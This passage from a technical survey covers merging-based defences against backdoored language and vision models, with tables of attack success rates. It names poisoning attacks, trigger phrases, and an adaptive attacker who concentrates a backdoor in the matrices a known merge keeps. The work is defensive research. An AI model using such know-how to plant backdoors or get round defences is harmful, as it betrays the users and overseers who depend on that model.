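Averaging n models preserves the change they all share and shrinks the backdoor to 1/n of its size. Any backdoors in the other models shrink by the same factor if they differ from one another. A backdoor present in every model would survive as part of the shared change.

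Real task vectors don't split so neatly, because two models can learn the same task through different weight changes. The effect on the output is also not exactly proportional to 1/n. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyse a network with two layers, W₁ and W₂, and no activation function. If a backdoor changes the layers by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, it changes the matrix that the network applies to its input by

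W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Averaging with n − 1 clean models divides the first two terms by n and the last by n². The last term was usually much smaller than the others in the tests, so 1/n is a good approximation for such simple networks.

### Why the attack success rate can drop suddenly

Halving a backdoor's effect on the output does not necessarily halve the attack success rate (ASR). A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a weakened backdoor succeeds as long as the attacker's class still scores highest.

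Suppose a clean model scores the true class of a triggered input 2 points above the attacker's class, and the full backdoor adds 10 points to the attacker's class. If the backdoor's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the attacker's class leads by 3 points with two models, 1.3 with three and 0.5 with four. The classes tie with five models, and the true class leads with six. The number of models needed to reverse the prediction differs between inputs, so the ASR over a whole test set may stay high for the first few models and then fall steeply.

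*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) measured such a drop in a language model. The ASR was 91.7% when two models were averaged, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and zero with six or seven. The backdoor was designed to work in merged models, so an ordinary backdoor might disappear with fewer models. The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a small test set, but the drop from three to four models is too large to be noise.

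An ordinary backdoor disappeared sooner in the image model CLIP. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) merged a CLIP model containing a BadNets patch backdoor with five clean models trained for other tasks. Each task vector was multiplied by 0.3, close to its weight in an average of three models. The ASR on CIFAR-100 fell from 100% to 5.0%, and four other merging methods brought it below 4%.

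Zhang and colleagues also plotted the features that the merged model extracted from triggered images. With the backdoored task vector at full strength, the features formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As they reduced the vector's weight, the features left the cluster and spread out according to the images' content. This supports the dilution argument, but also shows that the number of models needed depends on the backdoor and the task.

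### Six BERT models trained on the same reviews

For their main test, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned one clean BERT model and five backdoored ones on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Each backdoored model used a different attack, which poisoned 20% of the training data and had "negative" as its target label. BadNet inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" into a review, and InsertSent added the sentence "I watched this movie". The syntactic attack paraphrased the review to fit a fixed template, LWS replaced words with synonyms, and BITE added words associated with the target label.

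The table gives the ASR for each attack before merging and after three kinds of merge. The last column is the clean model's ASR.

| Attack | Before merging | With one clean model | Five backdoored models | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
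| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging all six models brought the ASR of every attack to within about 6 percentage points of the clean model's, except for LWS, which remained 10.5 points above. BITE's ASR remained high mostly because the clean model's ASR on BITE is already high. The averaged model's clean accuracy was 93.0%, slightly higher than any backdoored model's.

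Averaging five backdoored models together repaired them better than averaging any one of them with a single clean model. Each backdoored model had a weight of 1/5 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the result doesn't show that backdoored partners are better than clean ones.

Li, Arora and colleagues make a fairer comparison, always merging two models and using RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type. On SST-2, BadNet's ASR was 39.3% after averaging with a clean model, compared with 56.3% to 74.0% when the partner had a different backdoor. The clean partner was also best or tied for best against the other three attacks they tested. A backdoored partner therefore helps, but less than a clean one.

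The average of the BadNet and InsertSent models had an ASR of 56.3% for BadNet. Adding a third model with the LWS backdoor reduced this to 9.5%, and adding one with the syntactic backdoor instead reduced it to 5.9%, close to the clean model's 4.1%. These large drops fit the idea of a tipping point, since the weight on the BadNet model fell only from 1/2 to 1/3.

Averaging two models can be a much weaker defense on other data. On AG News, which has news stories on four topics, the BadNet attack still had an ASR of 65.4% after the backdoored model was averaged with a clean RoBERTa-large model, although the clean model's ASR was 1.9%. Module switching, which combines whole components of different models instead of averaging them, was developed in response to this weakness.

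### Comparison with defences that filter data

Arora and colleagues compared the six-model average with four other defences on four datasets. OLID contains tweets labelled as offensive or not, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The other defences work as follows:

- ABL uses suspected poisoned examples to make the model unlearn the backdoor during training.
- Z-Defense removes training examples that contain phrases suspiciously linked to one label.
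- ONION uses another language model, GPT-2, to remove words that look out of place in an input.
- DAN compares a model's internal features with those of known clean examples to filter out suspicious inputs.

The first two need the training data. The table gives the ASR averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Z-Defense | ONION | DAN | Weight averaging | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
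| SST-2 | 95.0% | 54.5% | 39.6% | 81.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57.1% | 88.8% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 51.1% | 40.8% | 57.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 39.2% | 35.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Weight averaging had the lowest ASR on SST-2 and AG News, and DAN had the lowest on OLID and QNLI. However, Arora and colleagues point out that DAN relies on knowing in advance how many test inputs are clean and how many are poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

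After averaging, ASR was highest on OLID, at about 50%, but a clean OLID model already has an ASR of 42.4%. The repair was less complete on QNLI, where ASR averaged 11 points above the clean model's, compared with 8 points on OLID. On QNLI, InsertSent still had an ASR of 28.9% and LWS 31.5%, both about 17 points above the clean model.

The effectiveness of the other defences varied much more between attacks than that of averaging. Z-Defense reduced InsertSent's success rate on SST-2 to 3.0% but left LWS's at 96.6%, probably because LWS's synonym substitutions don't create the repeated phrases that Z-Defense detects.

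### Partners trained on other datasets

Few defenders could find five other models trained on the same data. Arora and colleagues therefore averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews. The table gives the ASR on SST-2 after merging.

| Partners | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
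| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% | 30.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 50.5% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8% | 10.5% | 37.6% | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| All three | 13.1% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

With all three partners, BadNet's ASR was 13.1%, almost as low as in the six-model average, and clean accuracy fell from 92.5% before merging to 91.1%. The syntactic attack was harder to remove than with partners trained on SST-2, with an ASR of 30.1% compared with 19.2%.

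The choice of partner mattered as much as the number of models. The backdoored model has a weight of 1/2 in every two-model average, but BadNet's ASR was 59.3% with a clean SST-2 partner, 78.0% with Amazon and 99.5% with IMDB. For InsertSent, only 23.9% of attacks still worked with the Amazon partner, while nearly all did with IMDB. The size of the backdoor in weight space was the same each time, so it cannot explain these gaps.

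A partner also affects how far the true class leads in the merged model's scores, a lead of 2 points without the backdoor in the earlier example. A partner that scores the true class well above the other on SST-2's short sentences could widen this lead, making the remaining backdoor less likely to overcome it. IMDB is also about films, but its reviews are long, and its standard training set is much smaller than those of Yelp and Amazon. Either difference could have reduced the IMDB model's lead for the true class on SST-2. Comparing the models' scores on clean SST-2 sentences would test this explanation, and a defender with a few clean examples could choose partners the same way.

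Arora and colleagues ran a harder test with eight sentiment models from Hugging Face, a public repository, without knowing how the models had been trained. Several were for tweets, and one was for poems. The group averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with every pair of these, which gave 28 combinations per attack. The ASR fell substantially compared with the backdoored model alone, and for BITE it came close to that of a clean model. This is the most realistic of their classification tests, because a defender could download similar models.

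### When the backdoored model trained for longer

Averaging also works less well if the backdoored model has trained for longer than the model it is averaged with. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for 3, 6 or 9 epochs and averaged them in pairs. Averaging a backdoored model trained for 9 epochs with a clean one trained for 3 gave an ASR of 67.3%, well above that of the other combinations.

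Longer training can move a model farther from its pretrained weights and make its predictions more confident. A backdoor from a 9-epoch model may therefore be stronger after halving than one from a 3-epoch model. A partner model trained for only 3 epochs may also add less to the score of the true class. An equal average gives both models a weight of 1/2 but does not correct for differences in the size of their task vectors.

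The problem largely disappeared when more models were averaged. Six models with three possible training lengths give 729 combinations, of which the group tested a random 200. The ASR varied somewhat but stayed close to the clean model's. But a random set of six rarely combines one long-trained backdoored model with five short-trained ones, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who deliberately trains for longer than everyone else.

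### Poisoning rates and poisoned pretrained weights

The six-model average worked about equally well at different poisoning rates. For LWS on SST-2, the ASR after merging was 26.8% with 1% of the training data poisoned and 32.0% with 20% poisoned. For BadNet, it was 13.3% and 12.7%, respectively. Results were also similar in 200 random combinations of models with different poisoning rates.

Two-model averages were less consistent. When Li, Arora and colleagues averaged a RoBERTa-large model containing BadNet with one containing InsertSent, the ASR of InsertSent was 7.4% at a poisoning rate of 20% but 27.2% at 1%. LWS averaged with BadNet showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 50.3% at 20% and 28.9% at 1%. A lower poisoning rate therefore does not always make a backdoor easier to dilute.

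Most of these attacks poison the fine-tuning data, but RIPPLEs poisons the pretrained weights so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Arora and colleagues used it to poison BERT, fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean SST-2 reviews, and averaged the result with their other backdoored models. Averaging neutralised the attack because the other models came from an ordinary copy of BERT. If all the models had started from the same poisoned weights, the backdoor would have been in W_pre, which averaging leaves unchanged.

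### Fisher and TIES merging

A plain average gives every parameter of every model the same weight. Fisher merging gives more weight to parameters that affect a model's predictions more. TIES merging discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each remaining parameter, it then picks a direction, either increase or decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction.

With six models, the merging method made little difference. The average ASR on SST-2 was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher and 22.8% for TIES. TIES was slightly better than plain averaging on OLID and QNLI, and slightly worse on AG News. When Arora and colleagues used partner models from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, TIES was worse than plain averaging.

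TIES weakened backdoors much less than plain averaging in the two-model text tests by Li, Arora and colleagues. After merging with a clean RoBERTa-large model, the BadNet attack on SST-2 had an ASR of 69.2% with TIES and 39.3% with the plain average. This is probably because TIES is designed to stop models from diluting one another's skills. If only the backdoored model makes a large change to a parameter, TIES leaves out the partner's small or opposite change instead of averaging the two. This preserves a backdoor in the same way as a useful skill found in only one model.

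The pattern was different for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. When Li, Arora and colleagues merged a model containing BadNet with a clean one, the ASR was 10.2% with TIES and 19.4% with the plain average. The clean model, which had 98.8% accuracy, had an ASR of 10.1%. An accurate clean model would score about 10% if the count included images already in the target class, so merging with TIES probably removed almost all of the attack.

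### Larger language models

Arora and colleagues repeated the classification tests with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on two of the matrices in each attention layer. The table gives the ASR after merging.

| Attack | SST-2, Llama2 | SST-2, Mistral | QNLI, Llama2 | QNLI, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 7.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
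| InsertSent | 3.2% | 4.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Syntactic | 16.4% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| LWS | 20.7% | 20.7% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| BITE | 37.8% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 32.2% |

Before merging, BadNet's ASR on SST-2 was above 99% for both models. Most results on that dataset were slightly better than those for BERT, so dilution does not seem to depend on a small model or on full fine-tuning. BITE kept the highest ASR, as it did with BERT.

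These models were still choosing between two labels. Arora and colleagues also tested three backdoors in models that had been tuned to follow written instructions:

- In the first, a trigger phrase made the model classify text as positive. Averaging with one clean model reduced the ASR from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model.
- In the second, from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden triggers, or "trojans", a trigger made the model write a harmful string chosen by the attacker. Averaging with a clean model reduced the ASR from between 97.0% and 98.5% to 2.0%, whichever of three methods the model used to choose its words.
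- In the third, the attacker had trained the model to mention McDonald's in its answers. The share of answers that did so fell from 3.4% to 0.2%, but the attack had been weak to begin with.

Merging with a single clean model worked much better against the competition's backdoor than against BadNet in BERT. This may be partly because the competition's attack succeeds only if the model writes a fixed string, with every word right. A backdoor that still influences each word may rarely produce the whole string, so the low ASR does not rule out that the merged model's answers had changed in other ways.

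Averaging also recovered some of the ordinary ability that the competition's backdoor had damaged. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the backdoored model scored 45.3%, the merged model 53.0% and the clean model 57.0%. The merged model also scored between the other two on three other tests. But a defender who knew which model was clean could have used that model instead, since it had no backdoor and scored higher on all four tests. Merging is more useful when the suspect model has a skill that the clean one lacks, or when the defender cannot tell which model to trust.

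*BadJudge* (2025) tested averaging two poisoned models, both versions of Mistral-7B trained to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. A trigger in an answer made a poisoned grader give it the top score 93.8% of the time. The averaged model never gave triggered answers the top score, and their mean score fell from 4.9 to 1.6. Averaging also raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 45.0% to 53.8%. Continued fine-tuning on clean data left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.3% and lowered that agreement to 35.0%. The test used only 80 prompts, and the ASR counted only scores of 5, so it would not have reflected a weaker tendency to overrate triggered answers.

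## Switching modules and selecting merge partners

Averaging a suspect model with a single partner is often not enough to repair it, especially when the partner was trained on a different dataset. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged backdoored RoBERTa-large film-review classifiers with one clean model trained on IMDB reviews. The attack success rate was still between 56% and 84% for the four attacks they tried. On AG News, with a partner trained on BBC news stories, it was between 78% and 98%.

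A defender with so few partners has to choose more carefully what to combine. Li, Arora and colleagues' Module Switching Defense (MSD) takes each weight matrix unchanged from one of two models. They think of a backdoor as a shortcut through several matrices in sequence, and expect the shortcuts in separately trained models to lie in different places. Switching matrices should then break each shortcut but keep the ordinary skill that both models share.

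### The two-layer theorem

The theorem concerns the two-layer network, with no activation function, that Li and colleagues also used to analyse averaging. Models i and j start from the same pretrained W₁ and W₂, and fine-tuning changes each model's layers by its own ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. For an input x, let a be the difference between their outputs due to the first layer, and b the difference due to the second:

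a = W₂(ΔW₁ʲ − ΔW₁ⁱ)x

b = (ΔW₂ʲ − ΔW₂ⁱ)W₁x

If we ignore the small products of two changes, model j's output equals model i's output plus a + b. The averaged model lies halfway between them, ½‖a + b‖ from each, so its total distance from the two donors is ‖a + b‖. A switched model with i's first layer and j's second layer differs from i by b and from j by a, which gives a total of ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. The opposite switch has the same total. The theorem of Li and colleagues, that averaging moves no farther from the donors than switching does on average, is therefore the triangle inequality:

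‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖

Suppose the output is a single number, the score of the attacker's class, with a = 0.3 and b = −0.2. Suppose also that model i outputs 0, model j outputs 0.1 and the averaged model outputs 0.05. The averaged model's distances from the two donors then add up to 0.1. The switched models output −0.2 and 0.3, and for each of them the distances add up to 0.5.

A switched model can be far from both donors and still have a backdoor. If model i in this example is clean and model j is backdoored, one switched model scores the attacker's class lower than the clean model does, but the other scores it three times as high as the backdoored model does. The inequality also holds for clean inputs, where a large distance from both donors could mean lower accuracy.

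In this linear setting, the outputs of the two switched models average to the output of the averaged model. If one switched model gives the attacker's class a lower score than the averaged model does, the other gives it a higher score by the same amount, so the defender has to pick the right one. Li and colleagues support their selection step with a corollary, which guarantees that at least one switched model is at least as far from the donors as the averaged model is. But both switched models have the same total distance from the donors, so the defender cannot use this distance to choose between them.

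### Assigning the matrices of a transformer

A transformer layer has six main weight matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the input. The other two belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 of these matrices. If each matrix can come from either of two models, there are about 10⁴³ possible combinations.

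Li and colleagues rank these assignments with a score that penalises connected matrices from the same model:

F = −A_within − A_next − A_skip − B + D

- A_within counts connections inside a layer, such as query to key, where both matrices come from the same model.
- A_next counts such connections between one layer and the next.
- A_skip covers residual connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers. Its penalty halves with each layer of distance.
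- B grows when one model supplies more than its share of any type of matrix.
- D is the number of different patterns among the layers.

An evolutionary search starts from random assignments, repeatedly alters some of the better ones, and drops the lowest-scoring ones. It never runs a model, because the score depends only on the architecture. Two million generations took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor. A defender can reuse the result for any pair of models with that architecture, and each merge then takes 16 seconds, versus 10 for plain averaging.

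The score only roughly predicts how well an assignment removes a backdoor. When the team merged a clean model with a BadNet model, an assignment from a search that stopped early scored −94.2 and left an ASR of 39.4%, about the same as averaging. The assignment they adopted scored −75.0 and left 12.2%. On a merge of BadNet and InsertSent models, the adopted assignment left an average ASR of 22.0%. Assignments from two further searches, which scored −76.5 and −72.0, left 23.5% and 30.0%, so the highest-scoring of the three assignments had the worst result.

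The most important penalty was the one for consecutive layers. Without it, the average ASR rose by 10 to 25 percentage points in three tests. Removing the within-layer penalty had mixed effects and lowered the ASR by 10.7 points in one test.

### Choosing between the two candidates

An assignment fixes which matrices should come from the same model, but not which donor supplies each group, so two donors produce two candidates. The defender chooses between them using 50 clean examples per class, or as few as 20.

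The defender first looks for the attacker's target class. For each donor and for their plain average, the defender adjusts a random input until the model predicts a given class, then records the model's final-layer features. In a backdoored model, an input optimised towards the target class is likely to produce features similar to those the trigger produces, so the features for that class should differ most from those of clean examples of other classes. The defender then uses the averaged model's features for the suspected class as a proxy for the backdoor's features, and keeps the candidate whose features on clean examples of other classes are least similar to that proxy.

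On SST-2, Li and colleagues compared both candidates for six pairs of backdoored RoBERTa-large models. The selected candidates had an average ASR of 32.4%, and the rejected ones 41.9%. Picking at random would have given about 37.2%, which is 3 points below the 40.2% for plain averaging, so selection contributed more than switching did. The selected candidate had the lower ASR in four of the six pairs, and in the other two its ASR was at most 3.3 points higher. Part of MSD's advantage comes from clean examples, which plain averaging doesn't use.

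With 20 examples per class, the average ASR rose from 22.0% to 27.1% for BadNet and InsertSent but fell from 34.1% to 30.3% for BadNet and the syntactic attack.

### Results on film reviews and news

The table gives the ASR on SST-2 after merging two RoBERTa-large models. Where both models have backdoors, the ASR is averaged over both attacks. The clean model's ASR was 4.1% for BadNet, 2.2% for InsertSent, 12.8% for LWS and 16.5% for the syntactic attack.

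| Models merged | Weight averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and BadNet | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Clean and InsertSent | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Clean and LWS | 43.3% | 39.0% |
| Clean and syntactic | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| BadNet and syntactic | 46.4% | 34.1% |
| InsertSent and LWS | 29.2% | 25.8% |
| InsertSent and syntactic | 20.5% | 19.4% |
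| LWS and syntactic | 51.1% | 52.9% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the averaged model's. All the large improvements came in merges involving BadNet. In the six merges without it, switching lowered the ASR by at most 4.3 points and twice raised it slightly. Even the merge of BadNet with LWS still had an ASR of 40.4%, which is far from a repair.

On AG News, switching with a clean partner reduced InsertSent's ASR from 56.6% to 16.6% but raised the syntactic attack's from 36.4% to 48.0%. DARE, which randomly drops part of each task vector and enlarges the rest before merging, beat MSD in all four merges with a clean partner there. When both models had backdoors, however, DARE often removed one and kept the other. After it merged BadNet with LWS, the ASR was 3.5% for LWS but 99.3% for BadNet. DARE also needs a search of about 2.5 hours for every new pair.

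The advantage of switching over averaging shrinks at low poisoning rates and when a third model is merged. For three pairs that included BadNet, MSD beat averaging by 10 to 22 points when attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data. At 1%, MSD was 2 or 3 points better for two pairs and 8 points worse for BadNet with InsertSent. For four sets of three backdoored models, the average ASR was 9% to 21% with averaging and 9% to 18% with switching.

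### Results on images

For ten pairs of vision transformers on CIFAR-10, averaging left an ASR of 10% to 40%, and switching left 10% to 21%. A clean model's ASR was around 10%. Switching improved most on averaging when merging BadNet with PhysicalBA, an attack that uses a physical object as its trigger. Averaging left an ASR of 39.5% for that pair, and switching left 18.5%.

Switching can also reduce accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the average ASR of BadNet and WaNet from 8.6% to 0.4%, but clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 88.2% after averaging. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, averaging had already brought the ASR to 12% or less. Switching lowered it by less than another point and reduced clean accuracy by up to 1.9 points.

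### When some partners share a backdoor

Two downloaded models may have the same backdoor, for example because their trainers used the same poisoned data. Li and colleagues tested this with four SST-2 models, two sharing one backdoor and two sharing another. The table gives the average ASR and, for comparison, the result of switching with only one model of each kind.

| Backdoors | Averaging, four models | Switching, four models | Switching, two models |
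|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| BadNet and syntactic | 46.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |

Averaging four models gives the same ASRs as averaging two. This would happen if the four were two copies each of models A and B, because the average of A, A, B and B is the average of A and B. Models that learned the same trigger in separate training runs would have different weights, so averaging four of them might give different ASRs.

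Switching worked better than averaging in all three cases, but the extra models hardly improved it. With BadNet and LWS, a defender who noticed the shared backdoors and kept only one model of each kind would have lowered the ASR from 55.7% to 40.4%.

Merging also removes backdoors less effectively when the models have different target labels. When BadNet targeted "negative" and InsertSent targeted "positive", the mean ASR was 59.2% after averaging and 43.0% after switching, about twice as high as when both targeted "negative". In another test, where both models used BadNet's trigger but had opposite targets, averaging left one backdoor with an ASR of 78.0% and the other with 2.4%, while switching left 38.7% and 16.0%. If every partner has the same backdoor with the same target, neither method has clean weights to use.

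### An attacker who knows the assignment

Because the same assignment is used for every model of an architecture, an attacker could learn it in advance. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who froze the matrices that the assignment would discard and kept training the others on poisoned data. This should concentrate the backdoor in the matrices that the merge keeps. The defender responded by using two other assignments, found by searches with different random seeds.

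Merging the prepared BadNet model with an InsertSent model gave an average ASR of 14.3% with one of these assignments and 31.5% with the second, compared with 34.5% for averaging. With the second assignment, BadNet's own ASR was 57.5%, up from 39.4% for an unprepared model. The published results do not include a merge with the assignment the attacker had prepared for, so they show how well a secret assignment works but not how badly a known one fails. An attacker could also prepare for many assignments at once. A defender would be safer running a private search than reusing a public assignment.

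### Replacing suspect matrices with a partner's

Tong and colleagues also work with whole matrices, but they use data to choose which ones to replace. Their method, Guided Module Substitution (GMS), repairs one suspect model with one partner. The defender needs part of the suspect model's training data, including any poisoned examples, though a small part such as 1% can be enough. GMS therefore suits a company that discovers a backdoor in its own model, but not someone who downloaded a model without its training data.

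The defender draws a random sample as an approximately clean set. The examples that the suspect model classifies with the greatest confidence become an approximately poisoned set, because backdoored models tend to be very confident about triggered inputs. GMS then looks for the combination of matrices that maximises

(1 − α) · (fall in ASR) + α · (1 − fall in accuracy)

with α = 0.4. The ASR here is the share of the suspected poisoned examples that still receive their poisoned label.

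The search begins with the partner's version of all six matrix types in every layer. Each step restores the suspect model's version of either one matrix type across the selected layers or one whole layer, using the change with the best score. The search stops after five steps without improvement and takes about four minutes for RoBERTa-large on one GPU. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Model | SST-2, BadNet | SST-2, LWS | AG News, BadNet | AG News, LWS |
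|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 96.0% / 100% | 95.4% / 98.0% | 95.1% / 99.9% | 94.5% / 99.6% |
| Partner alone | 89.1% / 7.4% | 89.1% / 10.8% | 70.2% / 1.5% | 70.2% / 1.8% |
| Weight averaging | 94.8% / 84.4% | 94.8% / 58.8% | 94.1% / 92.7% | 93.9% / 78.0% |
| GMS | 91.6% / 4.5% | 91.7% / 9.7% | 91.0% / 2.5% | 91.7% / 3.2% |

GMS removed nearly all of each backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. On SST-2, the IMDB partner already had a low ASR and 89.1% accuracy, so the repaired model was less than 3 points more accurate than the partner alone. The repair was far more useful on AG News, where it raised accuracy from the partner's 70% to more than 90%.

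The search also tolerates poisoned examples in the approximately clean set, though on SST-2 it seems to do so by relying on the partner, the IMDB model. When 40% or more of that set was poisoned, the repaired model had 89.1% accuracy, the same as the partner. On AG News, the repair failed when 80% of the set was poisoned, with an ASR of 99.8%.

### How much the choice of partner matters

None of these methods ranks possible partners before merging, but the experiments give some guidance. With GMS, any of the partners trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews lowered BadNet's ASR on SST-2 to between 3.8% and 5.4%. Plain averaging with one such partner was far less effective in the BERT tests of Arora and colleagues, and its results depended more on which partner was used. The choice still mattered for GMS against the harder LWS attack, where ASR was 12.6% with the IMDB partner and 23.2% with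 the Yelp partner.

Tong and colleagues report that a backdoored partner also works if its backdoor differs from the suspect model's. A partner with the syntactic backdoor reduced BadNet's ASR from 100% to 4.5%, while a partner with the same BadNet trigger left it at 100%. But these tests measured the ASR only with the suspect model's trigger. GMS starts from the partner's matrices, and its search doesn't penalise the partner's backdoor because the poisoned set comes from the suspect model's data. The repaired model may therefore contain the partner's backdoor.

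Replacing whole matrices seems to remove a backdoor more thoroughly than averaging. Tong and colleagues retrained repaired SST-2 models on 0.1% of the poisoned training data, a test similar to the one Min and colleagues used to revive backdoors after other repairs. This retraining raised the ASR from 3.8% to 11.9% for GMS, close to the 9.5% of a clean model retrained the same way, and from 84.4% to 98.2% for averaging.

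### Masking parameters in a multi-task merge

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Defense-Aware Merging (DAM) for defenders who want a merged model that performs several tasks. DAM learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each parameter and multiplies every task vector by it. A value of 0 returns the parameter to its pretrained setting. The "safety-aware subspace" consists of the changes that remain after masking. The method assumes that the pretrained model is clean, and it needs unlabelled test images from every task.

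Yang and colleagues describe two masks, one to reduce conflicts between tasks and one to suppress backdoors, but their implementation uses a single mask for both. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the weight of each task vector in the merge so that the merged model becomes more confident on the test images.
2. For each task, adjust a perturbation, a pattern added to the images, as a substitute for the unknown trigger.
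3. Adjust the mask to minimise L(clean images) + α · L(perturbed images).

The loss L is entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class. A model that confidently gives the attacker's label on a perturbed image also has low entropy, so the loss does not directly reward correct answers. The perturbation step also lowers this loss, so it does not work against the mask. It is therefore unclear why training should remove a backdoor, and the evidence for DAM has to come from its results.

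The main test merged six CLIP models, each for a different image task. The two models for the satellite-image sets RESISC45 and EuroSAT had a backdoor from TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers. The table compares DAM with plain averaging and two merging methods that have no backdoor defence: AdaMerging, which learns a merging weight for each layer of each model, and Concrete, which adds a mask to reduce conflicts between tasks.

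| Method | Average accuracy | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | Average ASR, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2% | 42.1% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| Weight averaging | 71.5% | 86.2% | 100% | 53.8% |
| AdaMerging | 85.5% | 54.9% | 91.5% | 37.1% |
| Concrete | 85.9% | 46.0% | 95.7% | 37.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 43.4% | 85.6% | 35.8% |

DAM lowered the ASR on RESISC45 to near the clean model's, but the EuroSAT backdoor still worked on 85.6% of triggered images. Most of the fall in average ASR came from learning the merging weights, which AdaMerging does with no defense against backdoors. The masks lowered it by another 1.3 points. They helped more when four of the six models had backdoors, where average ASR was 36.1% for DAM and 40.7% for AdaMerging. DAM took 35 minutes on one GPU, compared with 44 to 49 minutes for merging and then repairing separately.

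Merging can also raise the ASR on tasks whose own model was clean, which Yang and colleagues call backdoor transfer. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the ASR was 36.2% for the clean model and 73.2% after plain averaging. However, averaging lowered clean accuracy on SVHN from 96.3% to 66.0%, so some of the extra attack successes may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's label. With DAM, accuracy on SVHN was 92.7% and the ASR was 47.1%.

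These results also show that the number of merge partners does not by itself determine whether merging removes a backdoor. Averaging six models trained on the same film reviews nearly removed most of the backdoors in Arora and colleagues' tests, but averaging six models trained for different tasks left EuroSAT's ASR at 100%. The five other models had not learned to classify EuroSAT images, so they contributed little toward the correct answer.

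Yang and colleagues then added one clean model for each of the two attacked tasks, which lowered the average ASR with DAM from 35.8% to 24.5%. With the same extra models, a simpler defence based on weight averaging reached 29.5%, still lower than DAM without them. Adding a clean partner for the attacked task therefore helped more than learning which parameters to mask.

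## Merging defences for generative language models and LoRA adapters

Most of the merges described so far repaired classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A model that writes text has no such list, so an attacker can try to make it produce harmful advice, a brand name or malicious code. Module switching finds the target class by testing classes one by one, a search that has no equivalent when the output can be any text. *BadJudge* raises the same objection to defences that reconstruct the trigger by going through all possible outputs.

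It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked in a generative model than in a classifier. A classifier's answer either matches a label or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a generated paragraph is harmful or helpful. A damaged model that writes nonsense may count as harmless, so a low ASR means little without a measure of how good the model's ordinary answers are.

A defender may also suspect an adapter instead of a complete model. Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and users often combine them with a base model and deploy the result after only a quick check. Users usually trust the base model and may run several adapters on one copy of it. Merging full weights would produce a separate large model for each task, so some defenders want to work on the adapter and leave the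 base frozen.

### Training a clean merge partner

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a defender who sends a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside firm for fine-tuning. The model that comes back may have a backdoor. The defender still has the original model and some clean data, and can therefore train a merge partner instead of searching for one:

1. Fine-tune the original model with LoRA on about 10% of the training data.
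2. Add the adapter's product BA to the pretrained weights W₀, which gives a complete clean model.
3. Merge this model with the suspect model.
4. When using the merged model, add dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords, to draw attention away from a possible trigger.

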